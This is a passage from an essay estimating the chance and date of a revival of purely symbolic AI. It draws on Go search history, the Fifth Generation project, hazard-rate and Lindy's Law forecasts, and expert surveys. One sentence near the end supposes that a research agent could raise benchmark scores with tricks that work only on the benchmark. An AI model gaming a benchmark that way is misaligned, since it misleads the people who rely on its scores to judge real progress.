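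In 2001, the Web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, publicized the Semantic Web, a plan to make websites readable by machines. Website owners would label their pages with formal statements, and software would reason about those statements to do things like book a doctor's appointment. Labeling took work and brought the owners little benefit, so the plan ran into the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Some labels survive, such as those that give search engines a product's price, but language models can now read the ordinary text without labels.

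### Random games of Go

The Go revival is the most encouraging of these cases for symbolic AI, because it came from a better search method and needed no neural network. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly et al., 2012) explains why the search methods that worked in chess had failed in Go. A Go player has about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, and a game lasts about 300 turns, compared with 57. A chess program can also judge a position fairly well by counting pieces, but nobody could write a comparable formula for Go, and the best attempts judged positions only as well as a beginner would.

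In 1993 Bernd Brügmann wrote a Go program that judged moves without a formula. For each move, it played out the rest of the game many times with largely random moves and counted the wins. Random play is terrible Go, but a move that leads to wins in 70% of the random games is probably better than one that leads to wins in 50%. The program was weak, and few people pursued the idea for the next ten years.

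The Chessprogramming wiki credits the breakthrough to two advances in 2006. Rémi Coulom combined random games with a search tree, a method now known as Monte Carlo tree search. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári supplied a rule, called UCT, for choosing which move to examine next. It picks the move with the highest value of

W/n + C√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of random games that began with this move, W is how many of them the player won, N is the number of random games from the position in total, and C controls how much the program explores.

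Suppose C is 1, move A has won 60 of 100 games, and move B has won 5 of 10. A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82, and B scores 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19. The program tries B again, because ten games are too few to rule it out. If B's record falls to 20 wins in 50 games, its score drops to 0.72 and the program returns to A. The program applies the same rule at every position in its tree, so it searches promising lines much more deeply than poor ones.

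Random games replaced the formula that nobody could write. Programmers later added patterns from expert games and some hand-written knowledge, but the basic method needs only the rules of Go, which determine who has won.

The results soon showed in the rankings. Amateur Go ranks count down from 30 kyu to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan. Each step is worth about one handicap stone.

| Year | Program | Approximate rank |
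|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Handtalk | 6 kyu |
| Before 2006 | The Many Faces of Go | 6 kyu |
| 2009 | Zen | 1 dan |
| 2010 | Zen | 3 dan |
| 2011 | Zen | 4 dan |
| January 2012 | Zen | 5 dan |
| March 2012 | Zen | 6 dan |

The 1997 figure is an estimate from three handicap games in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Gelly and colleagues give the rank for The Many Faces of Go. Zen's March 2012 rank comes from a players' discussion, *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), and its other ranks come from *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012). The programs ran on different hardware and the rating systems differ, so a difference of one or two ranks means little.

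According to computer-go.info, UCT also let Go programs benefit again from faster processors, which had hardly helped them between about 2000 and 2006. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) reports that a typical program won about 65% of its games against a copy with half the computing power, though the gains shrank with each doubling.

Tree search without neural networks led computer Go for about nine years before it became a component of neural systems. Programmers began to consider adding deep neural networks late in 2014. AlphaGo, which combined them with tree search, beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017.

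### Machines built for logic

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project to build computers for logical inference. The project cost ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). They built five models of a parallel inference machine, one with 512 processors, according to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

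Evan Tick, an American researcher who had spent a year at the project's institute, assessed the project as it was ending. He wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that most foreign researchers praised the vision and saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. The engineers had tried to outperform standard microprocessors, which got faster every year. Tick thought the project's less visible success was training a generation of computer scientists.

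Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply to critics that the project was meant for basic research, not commercial success. This fairly defends the spending, but basic research can also produce practical results later, and after more than thirty years no leading AI system runs on machines of this kind.

American companies had a similar experience with Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of American AI research. The market leader, Symbolics, launched its first machine in 1981 and lost over $25 million on sales of $104 million in its 1987 fiscal year. A former employee explains in *symbolics lisp machines* that rivals selling general-purpose workstations could use ever faster and cheaper chips from Intel, Motorola and IBM, while Symbolics had to develop its own. The company was slow to admit this because colleagues treated anyone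 who doubted the special hardware as an outsider.

### Did symbolic AI lose a lottery?

Perhaps symbolic AI was a good idea that lacked suitable hardware. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker 2020) uses its title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is neural networks, which became practical only once graphics chips were available. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

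Hooker counts symbolic AI among the early winners of the hardware lottery. Lisp and Prolog were well suited to logic, and several of the specialized AI machines of the 1980s were designed to suit them, while researchers who wanted to build neural networks had no convenient language. This helps explain why symbolic AI dominated for so long, but it doesn't explain the decline, because the standard processors that replaced the Lisp machines could also run Lisp.

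The argument is stronger for the present, because chip designers now optimize for neural networks. Hooker describes capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models that refine a whole text at once instead of writing it word by word. Symbolic search is also a poor fit for graphics chips, because it branches unpredictably and they work best when repeating one operation on a lot of data.

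Still, a shortage of suitable chips doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. AlexNet used a tiny fraction of its rivals' computing budget, and SAT solvers gained almost nothing when they went from 32 cores to 800. Hooker estimated in 2020 that a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, which is little compared with what AI companies now spend. If a symbolic prototype kept improving with more computation, someone would probably pay for the chip. Hooker concedes that such claims are hard to test because nobody can rerun history with different hardware.

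### Jumps measured in years of progress

AI Impacts' study of abrupt technological progress covers more cases, though its researchers also looked for dramatic ones. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how they gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden jumps. They then focused on suggestions that looked promising and had usable data.

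The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump "large" if it exceeded 100 years, and "robust" if they judged that it clearly broke an established trend.

Of the trends AI Impacts examined, 32% had at least one large, robust jump, and such jumps occurred on average about once per thousand years in each trend. AI Impacts warns that the 32% is at best an upper bound because of how it chose its cases. One forecaster later tried to avoid this bias by quickly judging 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, and guessed that about 4 of them, or 8%, would meet the standard for a large, robust jump. The two methods aren't directly comparable, but AI Impacts' selection of cases may have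 inflated the rate about fourfold.

Jumps of all sizes were most common in features of products, such as the size of ships, which had 4.6 jumps per trend compared with 0.7 for other trends. Several of the large jumps involved crossing the Atlantic, because a new technology can't affect the record until it can make the whole crossing. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but ships held the record until 1919, when a plane first flew across nonstop, about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone tracking airplanes separately could have predicted this jump. Sudden changes in the rate of progress also tended to coincide with jumps, so a jump was often the start of a faster trend.

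The transatlantic telegraph is the clearest revival among the ten events with large jumps. The first cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message, while the fastest ships took over a week to carry a letter. It failed after about a month, and the next working cable came eight years later. AI Impacts attributes most of the delay to a lack of support, and thinks the persistence of one businessman, Cyrus Field, may have brought the second cable forward by years. But Field's backers already knew that a cable could carry messages across the ocean, while investors in purely symbolic AI have not yet seen a comparable demonstration of general intelligence.

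A revival doesn't have to produce a jump of this kind. AI Impacts' method doesn't count it as a jump when a technology stalls for decades and then catches up with its old trend. In the 1990s, Go programs improved by a little under one stone a year, according to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. At that rate, a program ranked 6 kyu in 1997 would have reached about 5 dan by 2009, but Zen, which used Monte Carlo tree search, was only 1 dan that year. Monte Carlo tree search transformed computer Go without putting it ahead of its old trend, so a low rate of jumps doesn't imply an equally low rate of revivals.

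### Counting the failures

The estimated revival rate changes a lot with the choice of cases:

| Cases admitted | Revived | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the four full revivals | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| All nine, with genetic programming as a revival | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| All nine, with genetic programming as a failure | 4 | 9 | 44% |
| The same, without the telegraph | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| The same, with Cyc and passenger airships added | 3 | 10 | 30% |

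Each of these choices is defensible. The telegraph stalled for only eight years, and its engineers never gave up on it. Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation could count as one failure, since both failed because of competition from cheap standard chips. Even the lowest rate in the table is probably too high, because most failures are obscure, unlike Cyc and the Fifth Generation. If revivals are nine times as likely as failures to be remembered, as in the example with 100 methods, four revivals and five failures imply a true rate of about 8%.

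Stalls that have not yet ended bias the count in the other direction. In 2005 the same list would have contained only two revivals, the telegraph and SAT solving. Neural networks and random games in Go would have looked like failures. Some of today's failures may also recover, although the Lisp machine is less likely to than most because ordinary computers now do its job.

The competition matters too. AlexNet, Monte Carlo tree search and the telegraph all overtook rivals that had stalled or were improving only gradually. The Lisp and Fifth Generation machines had to compete with chips that improved every year, and they never caught up. Purely symbolic AI is in the same position as those machines because it has to compete with neural networks. Such a pattern is easy to find in nine cases after the fact, but it is a reason to expect a lower revival rate for symbolic AI than for stalled methods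 in general.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent disputes about AI's future are largely subjective disagreements about the history of technology. The revival count supports this argument, since two people who agree on every fact about these nine cases could defend revival rates as far apart as 8% and 56%.

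## Estimating the chance and date of a revival

Even an exact revival rate would leave out when the revival happens. It would also lump together three outcomes that need separate forecasts, each with a statement that someone can check on a fixed day. For December 2036, the statements might be these:

| Sense | Statement to check |
|---|---|
| Strong | A purely symbolic system completes at least as many of an examiner's new, varied tasks as the best public neural system, at a comparable cost. |
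| Component | The best public general system scores clearly lower on hard tasks with checkable answers when testers take away its solvers and proof checkers. |
| Product | On at least half of 20 tasks that an examiner picked in advance, rules from coding agents match trained networks in accuracy, running cost and a year of upkeep. |

For the component statement, testers would also have to stop the model from writing its own solver in Python, because a strong coding model could quickly replace the missing engine.

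Symbolic AI has already had its first successes as a component of AI systems and as a product of them. AlphaGeometry2's language models couldn't complete proofs without the symbolic engine, and programs written by coding agents have beaten trained networks on some fluid-control problems. Forecasting a revival in these two senses means judging how far such successes will spread. Symbolic AI has not yet had a first success in the strong sense, so a model of waiting times suits that forecast better.

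### Counting failed years

A hazard rate is the chance that something happens in the next year, given that it hasn't happened yet. If we knew that the hazard rate for a revival of purely symbolic AI was 1% every year, past years without a revival wouldn't change our estimate for the next one. But we don't know the rate, so each year without a revival is some evidence that it is low.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses this idea to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. The method starts from a puzzle of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know about the universe is that it has risen on each of N days. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise after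 you add two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

Laplace's rule greatly overestimates the chance of success in research. It would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and 91% within ten years. Davidson corrects this by starting with a much lower chance for the first year, which is equivalent to adding more imaginary failures.

With one imaginary success and v imaginary failures, the first year's chance of success is 1/(v + 1). The first year therefore fails with probability v/(v + 1), the second with probability (v + 1)/(v + 2), and so on. When you multiply these fractions, almost everything cancels, and the chance of m failures in a row is v/(v + m). After m failed years, the chance of success within the next t years is then

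t/(v + m + t)

The number v is also the number of years within which success had even odds at the start.

If symbolic AI's chance of success in the first year was 1 in 100, v is 99. Counting from 1990, soon after the expert systems business contracted, gives 36 failed years. The chance of success in the next ten years is then 10/(99 + 36 + 10), or 6.9%.

Both inputs are debatable. The count could start in 1956, when AI research began, or in 2012, when neural networks set a new standard to beat. The table's last column assumes that AI makes research five times faster, so ten years would produce 50 years' worth of attempts.

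| First year's chance | Counting from 1956 | From 1990 | From 2012 | From 1990, research five times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 7.8% | 10.5% | 13.7% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 27% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 4.6% |

The start date matters little when the first year's chance is low, because a few dozen failures are then no surprise. The estimate depends heavily on the first year's chance, which nobody can measure. Davidson used historical comparisons to estimate it for AGI. Eleven ambitious technologies that scientists had deliberately pursued took a median of 75 years, but the list is biased because all eleven succeeded. After allowing for this and looking at other comparisons, Davidson favored a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the best single guess. Those figures cover AGI by any method, so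 1 in 100 is generous for a purely symbolic route.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the method, found part of the model reasonable but called the first-year probability useless, because a "first trial" of AGI isn't clearly defined and so can't have a sensible probability. That is a fair complaint about the numbers, but we can still use the formula to work out what someone's assumptions imply and which of them matter.

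The formula has two faults that make 6.9% too high for symbolic AI. One is that it makes eventual success certain, since t/(v + m + t) approaches 100% as t grows, but stalled methods often never recover. If only 30% of them ever do, about the lowest rate that a list of well-known cases supports, the 36 failed years reduce the chance that symbolic AI will ever recover to 24%. Its chance of success within ten years then falls to 1.6%, or 6.5% with research five times faster.

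The formula also ignores how far away the goal is. Davidson says it overstates the chance of AGI in the few years after 2021, because AI systems then were nowhere near AGI. It overstates the near-term chance of purely symbolic AGI for the same reason. AlexNot solved 13% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles when the best neural systems were solving more than 90%, and solving puzzles is a small part of general intelligence.

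### The forecast it would have made in 2010

We can test the formula on neural networks, which had their breakthrough in 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. A forecaster in 2010 who started from the perceptron of 1958 would have counted 52 years without a breakthrough. With v at 99, the formula would have given a 2/(99 + 52 + 2), or 1.3%, chance of one within the next two years.

This miss is less serious than it looks, because any forecast that spreads its probability over many decades gives a low figure for any two years. The formula did reasonably well over a longer period. In 1958 it would have given neural networks a 35% chance of breaking through by 2012. We also chose neural networks as the test because they succeeded. If there were 100 stalled methods in 2010, each with a 1.3% chance, one or two would probably have succeeded by 2012. A fair test would score the formula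 on all 100.

The miss does show how much the formula leaves out, including the encouraging signs that were already public in 2010. Someone who weighed them might have given neural networks a 60% chance of succeeding at vision within twelve years. Assuming the same chance of success each year, that comes to 14% for the first two years, about ten times the formula's figure.

The formula also lowers its estimate after each failed year, so the chance it gave for the next year fell from 1% in 1958 to 0.66% in 2010, even though the real prospects were by then better than ever.

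### Lindy's Law

Scott Alexander makes a more optimistic calculation in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He is responding to people who think AGI must be far off because language models can't become AGI and a new paradigm is needed. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. Language models of the current type date from 2017, nine years ago, so the rule gives even odds of an equally important invention within the next nine years. For an invention as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the period is sixteen years.

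He gives the smaller shift a 25% chance of happening within three years and the larger one a 25% chance within five. Both figures follow from the hazard formula with v set to zero, which gives 3/(9 + 3) = 25% and 5/(16 + 5) ≈ 24%. He argues that even people who think AGI needs another breakthrough should therefore take seriously the chance that it arrives by the early 2030s.

If we apply the same rule to symbolic AI, 36 years without success give a 22% chance of success in the next ten years, three times the earlier estimate. But with v at zero, the chance of success in the first year is 100%. That can make sense for new paradigms, which have appeared several times, but it makes no sense for a purely symbolic system with general abilities, which nobody has ever built.

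Alexander isn't forecasting a symbolic revival either. He expects AGI to use neural networks because the brain is one. He says Yann LeCun expects the successor to language models to be another kind of deep learning, while Gary Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. Marcus answers "Probably so" in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, a reply to an earlier essay by Alexander. A forecaster could agree with all three and still give purely symbolic AI almost no chance.

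Readers commenting on Astral Codex Ten raised several objections, including that the argument draws a statistical conclusion from a single data point. Another reader pointed out that the predicted date keeps getting later. Even if a new paradigm will replace language models in eight years, someone using Lindy's Law seven years from now will expect them to last another sixteen.

A third reader defended the rule with an example from a video game. You are fighting monsters for a rare item and don't know how often it appears. The longer you go without finding it, the rarer it probably is, and the longer you should expect to wait. The reader who had complained about the receding date accepted this for cases where we know nothing else, but pointed out that we know quite a lot about AI, including that the gaps between major inventions have been shrinking.

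Alexander had partly anticipated this. He writes that later discoveries may be harder to make, but fields also attract more researchers, and the two effects usually cancel out. He thinks the enormous growth in AI research will make the next paradigm arrive sooner than Lindy's Law predicts.

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* argues that AI companies have little reason to bet on anything else while larger language models keep giving better results. If the improvement stopped, companies would try alternatives that people had already proposed, and symbolic AI would get a serious trial along with many other ideas. The paper cites OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, as a sign that companies can change their methods when the old ones bring diminishing returns. The date of a symbolic revival therefore depends partly on when neural networks stall, and they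 show no sign of it yet.

### Waiting for a bus

Another comment on Astral Codex Ten gives an example that works the opposite way from the video game. If buses come about every 20 minutes and you have waited 17, the next one is probably close. The longer you have waited, the more likely a bus is to arrive in the next minute.

Some breakthroughs depend on an input that people can measure, as neural networks depended on data and chips. A forecaster who had known how much of each they needed could have estimated the date of the breakthrough from a graph of supply.

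Computing power is still getting cheaper. According to a comment on *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, it costs about $200,000 to run roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime (3 × 10²³ operations, by one rough estimate), and this should fall to around $30,000 in five years. The commenter thinks cheap computing would make it easier for a new paradigm to produce AGI, but wouldn't by itself justify putting the probability of that within ten years above about 25%. The effect should be much smaller for symbolic AI, since symbolic search soon stops benefiting from extra processor time.

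Other breakthroughs depend on a new idea, and mathematical conjectures are the best-documented example. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when people proposed and settled them, which AI Impacts compiled in 2014 and updated in 2020. Many were still open, and leaving those out would have made conjectures seem easier to solve than they are. The researchers therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics. It takes the conjectures still open at each age and calculates what share of them mathematicians then solved.

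The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. An open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any year, however long it had been open, and about a 6% chance over ten years. This is close to the hazard formula's 6.9% for symbolic AI, although the formula's figure is based on a guess rather than data.

Bergal warns that the list may be biased. People may remember an old conjecture mainly because someone solved it, which would make the waits look too short, or they may remember the hardest conjectures best, which would make the waits look too long.

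### When AI has the ideas

The 117-year half-life describes mathematics done by people. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven in September 2026, and by October AI had settled hundreds of other important open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

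Nobody could have predicted this from Bergal's curve. If 100 notable conjectures were open at the start of 2026, mathematicians would settle fewer than one during the year at the old rate. If ten were settled, the hazard rate rose about seventeenfold. The change could also be hard to see in an updated version of the curve, which sorts conjectures by age. The Jacobian conjecture was almost 90 years old when AI disproved it, and other problems settled in 2026 were much younger, so the new results would be scattered along the curve. Plotting solutions by calendar year would show the jump.

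Mathematicians had been waiting for ideas, and many of those ideas came to depend on the ability of AI models, which people could measure and watch grow. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the first attempts at Google DeepMind to 2018, calls the early work a niche, and describes the summer of 2025 as an inflection point. Models later solved more than half of the problems in First Proof, a set of research-level questions, which the article compares to finishing graduate school. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that, according to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, on the first attempt, a problem he had already spent considerable time on.

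If AI made symbolic AI research five times faster, the hazard formula's estimate of the chance of success in the next ten years would rise from 6.9% to 27%. The even-odds date would move from 135 to 27 years away, or about 2053, assuming that success is possible at all. The factor of five is only an illustration. In Davidson's similar calculation for AGI, counting researchers' work instead of calendar years raised the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting computing power raised it to 15%.

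But AI can speed up symbolic research only if someone uses it for that. Few people have tried to build a purely symbolic general AI since 1990, so each year since then may have been worth only a tenth of a year at full effort. The past failures would then add up to less than four years of full effort, which makes them weaker evidence against a revival. But if effort stays that low, the next ten years amount to only one year of full effort, and the chance of success is about 1%. If AI makes that work five times faster, the chance rises to 4.6%.

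AI is also better at problems with a clear test of success. A conjecture has an exact statement, and a proof checker can confirm the answer. Building a purely symbolic system with general abilities is a vaguer goal, so a research agent would have to judge its progress by benchmark scores. It could raise those scores with tricks that work only on the benchmark, as people have often done.

### What experts and crowds expected

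The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, just as neural networks were becoming the dominant method in image recognition. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and respondents could choose several. Nearly half chose cognitive science, about 40% chose neural networks, and about 20% chose logic-based systems. These experts already favored neural networks over logic, but they didn't see them as the obvious winner.

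According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the vast majority of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who answered a 2025 survey said that neural networks alone won't be enough to match or surpass human intelligence, and most thought that doing so would take a lot of symbolic AI. This supports a revival only in the component sense, in which symbolic AI is added to neural networks rather than replacing them. The answers may also depend on whether members count a language model running Python as already including symbolic AI.

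Barnett asked forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* In late 2024, the median of 267 forecasts was 95%. The mean was 84.8%, so a minority must have given much lower probabilities. For example, the mean would be about the same if 86% of the forecasters said 95% and the rest said 20%.

The median leaves 5% for everything else, which includes computer simulations of the brain, learning methods that nobody has invented yet, and symbolic AI. The question also concerns only the first AGI, so a purely symbolic system could still arrive later. Even so, we can combine the 5% with Lindy's Law as a rough check. By Alexander's reasoning, a shift as large as deep learning has a 38% chance of arriving within ten years. If 5% of such shifts were purely symbolic, the chance of a symbolic one in that time would be about 2%.

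Past forecasts of AI progress give some indication of how far to trust these opinions. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

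Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most and often still too low. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. On a programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year before that. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024, that nobody could tell in early 2025 whether this would last, and that the forecasts split the difference between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. (Forecasters were about right to expect little effect on employment and GDP.)

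Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Every error on Todd's list came from expecting systems built on neural networks to improve too slowly. For a revival in the strong sense, symbolic AI would have to compete with those systems, so the errors are a poor reason to think experts are underestimating its chances too.

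Individual opinions can also be unstable. One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* admits that after talking to some colleagues they expect superintelligence in less than ten years, but after talking to others they expect it to take decades.

### A target that keeps moving

The hazard formula counts any success as a success, but a purely symbolic system would also have to catch neural systems that keep improving.

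METR's figures indicate that neural systems can handle 27-hour software tasks and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. A symbolic prototype that could manage only one-minute tasks would be almost eleven doublings behind. If the prototype doubled its task length every three months, it would catch up in less than three years if neural systems stopped improving today, but in sixteen years if they kept up their present pace. No trend like this is likely to last sixteen years, so the exact figure means little, but the comparison shows that a stall in neural networks could help symbolic AI more than a modest breakthrough of its own.

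Faster research doesn't help symbolic AI catch up with neural networks if it speeds up work on both. AI companies will use their best models first to improve those same models.

A reasonable rough estimate of the chance of a revival in the strong sense by 2036 is 1%. The hazard formula, with an allowance for methods that never recover, gave a 1.6% chance of a breakthrough by then at the present pace of research and 6.5% with research five times faster. If a symbolic system that broke through had a one in four chance of catching the leaders by 2036, the range would become 0.4% to 1.6%. The one in four and the 30% of methods that ever recover are both guesses, but a forecaster would need to be optimistic about nearly every input at once to reach 10%. On these assumptions, a strong revival will more likely than not never happen, so there is no date by which its chance reaches 50%.

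The odds for the other two senses rest more on judgment than on a formula. About 80% seems right for the component statement. Exact solvers need little computing power, and a neural network that imitated one would use far more to get a less reliable answer. The main risk is that future models reason so well without tools that the loss from not using them is too small to measure, as happened with Olympiad problems in 2025.

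The chance that the product statement comes true depends most on the list of tasks. If half of the 20 tasks involve photographs or free text, rules written by agents would have to win almost all the others to reach ten, and 25% is a high estimate. If the list contains only control, scheduling and configuration, 75% is more plausible.

### What to watch for

Good evidence could change a 1% estimate quickly. If a result is 20 times as likely to appear in a world where a strong revival is coming by 2036 as in one where it isn't, seeing that result would raise the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. A result that is only twice as likely would raise the estimate to about 2%.

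For a revival in the strong sense, steady improvement with more computing power would be more informative than a single high score. Researchers would run the same purely symbolic learner with ten, a hundred and a thousand times the computing power, and its errors on hidden tasks would fall each time. The tasks should come from several subjects, so that nobody could build the answers into the learner's starting concepts. The evidence would be even stronger if the learner used ordinary text and beat a small neural network trained on the same text. To track progress in neural networks, forecasters should watch METR's doubling time. If it grew from 3.6 months to more than a year and stayed there, companies would have a reason to look at alternatives.

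Evidence about components should come from comparing each new model's performance with the engine on and off. If the engine still helps as models improve, it does something the network can't easily learn. Otherwise it was making up for a temporary weakness, as the Schema software may have done for game-playing models in 2026. A reduced need for training data also counts as evidence. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao told Scientific American that a purely neural system would need 700,000 examples to answer questions about objects in a scene with 99% accuracy. A network that recognizes the objects, combined with a symbolic program that reasons about them, needs a tenth as many for the same accuracy, and gets 92% right with a hundredth. That comparison is worth repeating with a current model, which may need few new examples.

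The number of papers on neurosymbolic AI is a much weaker sign. It has climbed steeply since about 2021, according to the same article, but more papers can use the label without the systems improving.

For products, the most useful evidence would come from ordinary businesses. A garage chain might let an agent write its diagnostic rules, switch the model off, and publish the error rate a year later, after new cars had come onto the market. It would also have to report what it paid for updates and how often a person had to step in. If agents kept the rules accurate for less than it cost to retrain a network, other companies would probably do the same within a year or two, and forecasters could count them.
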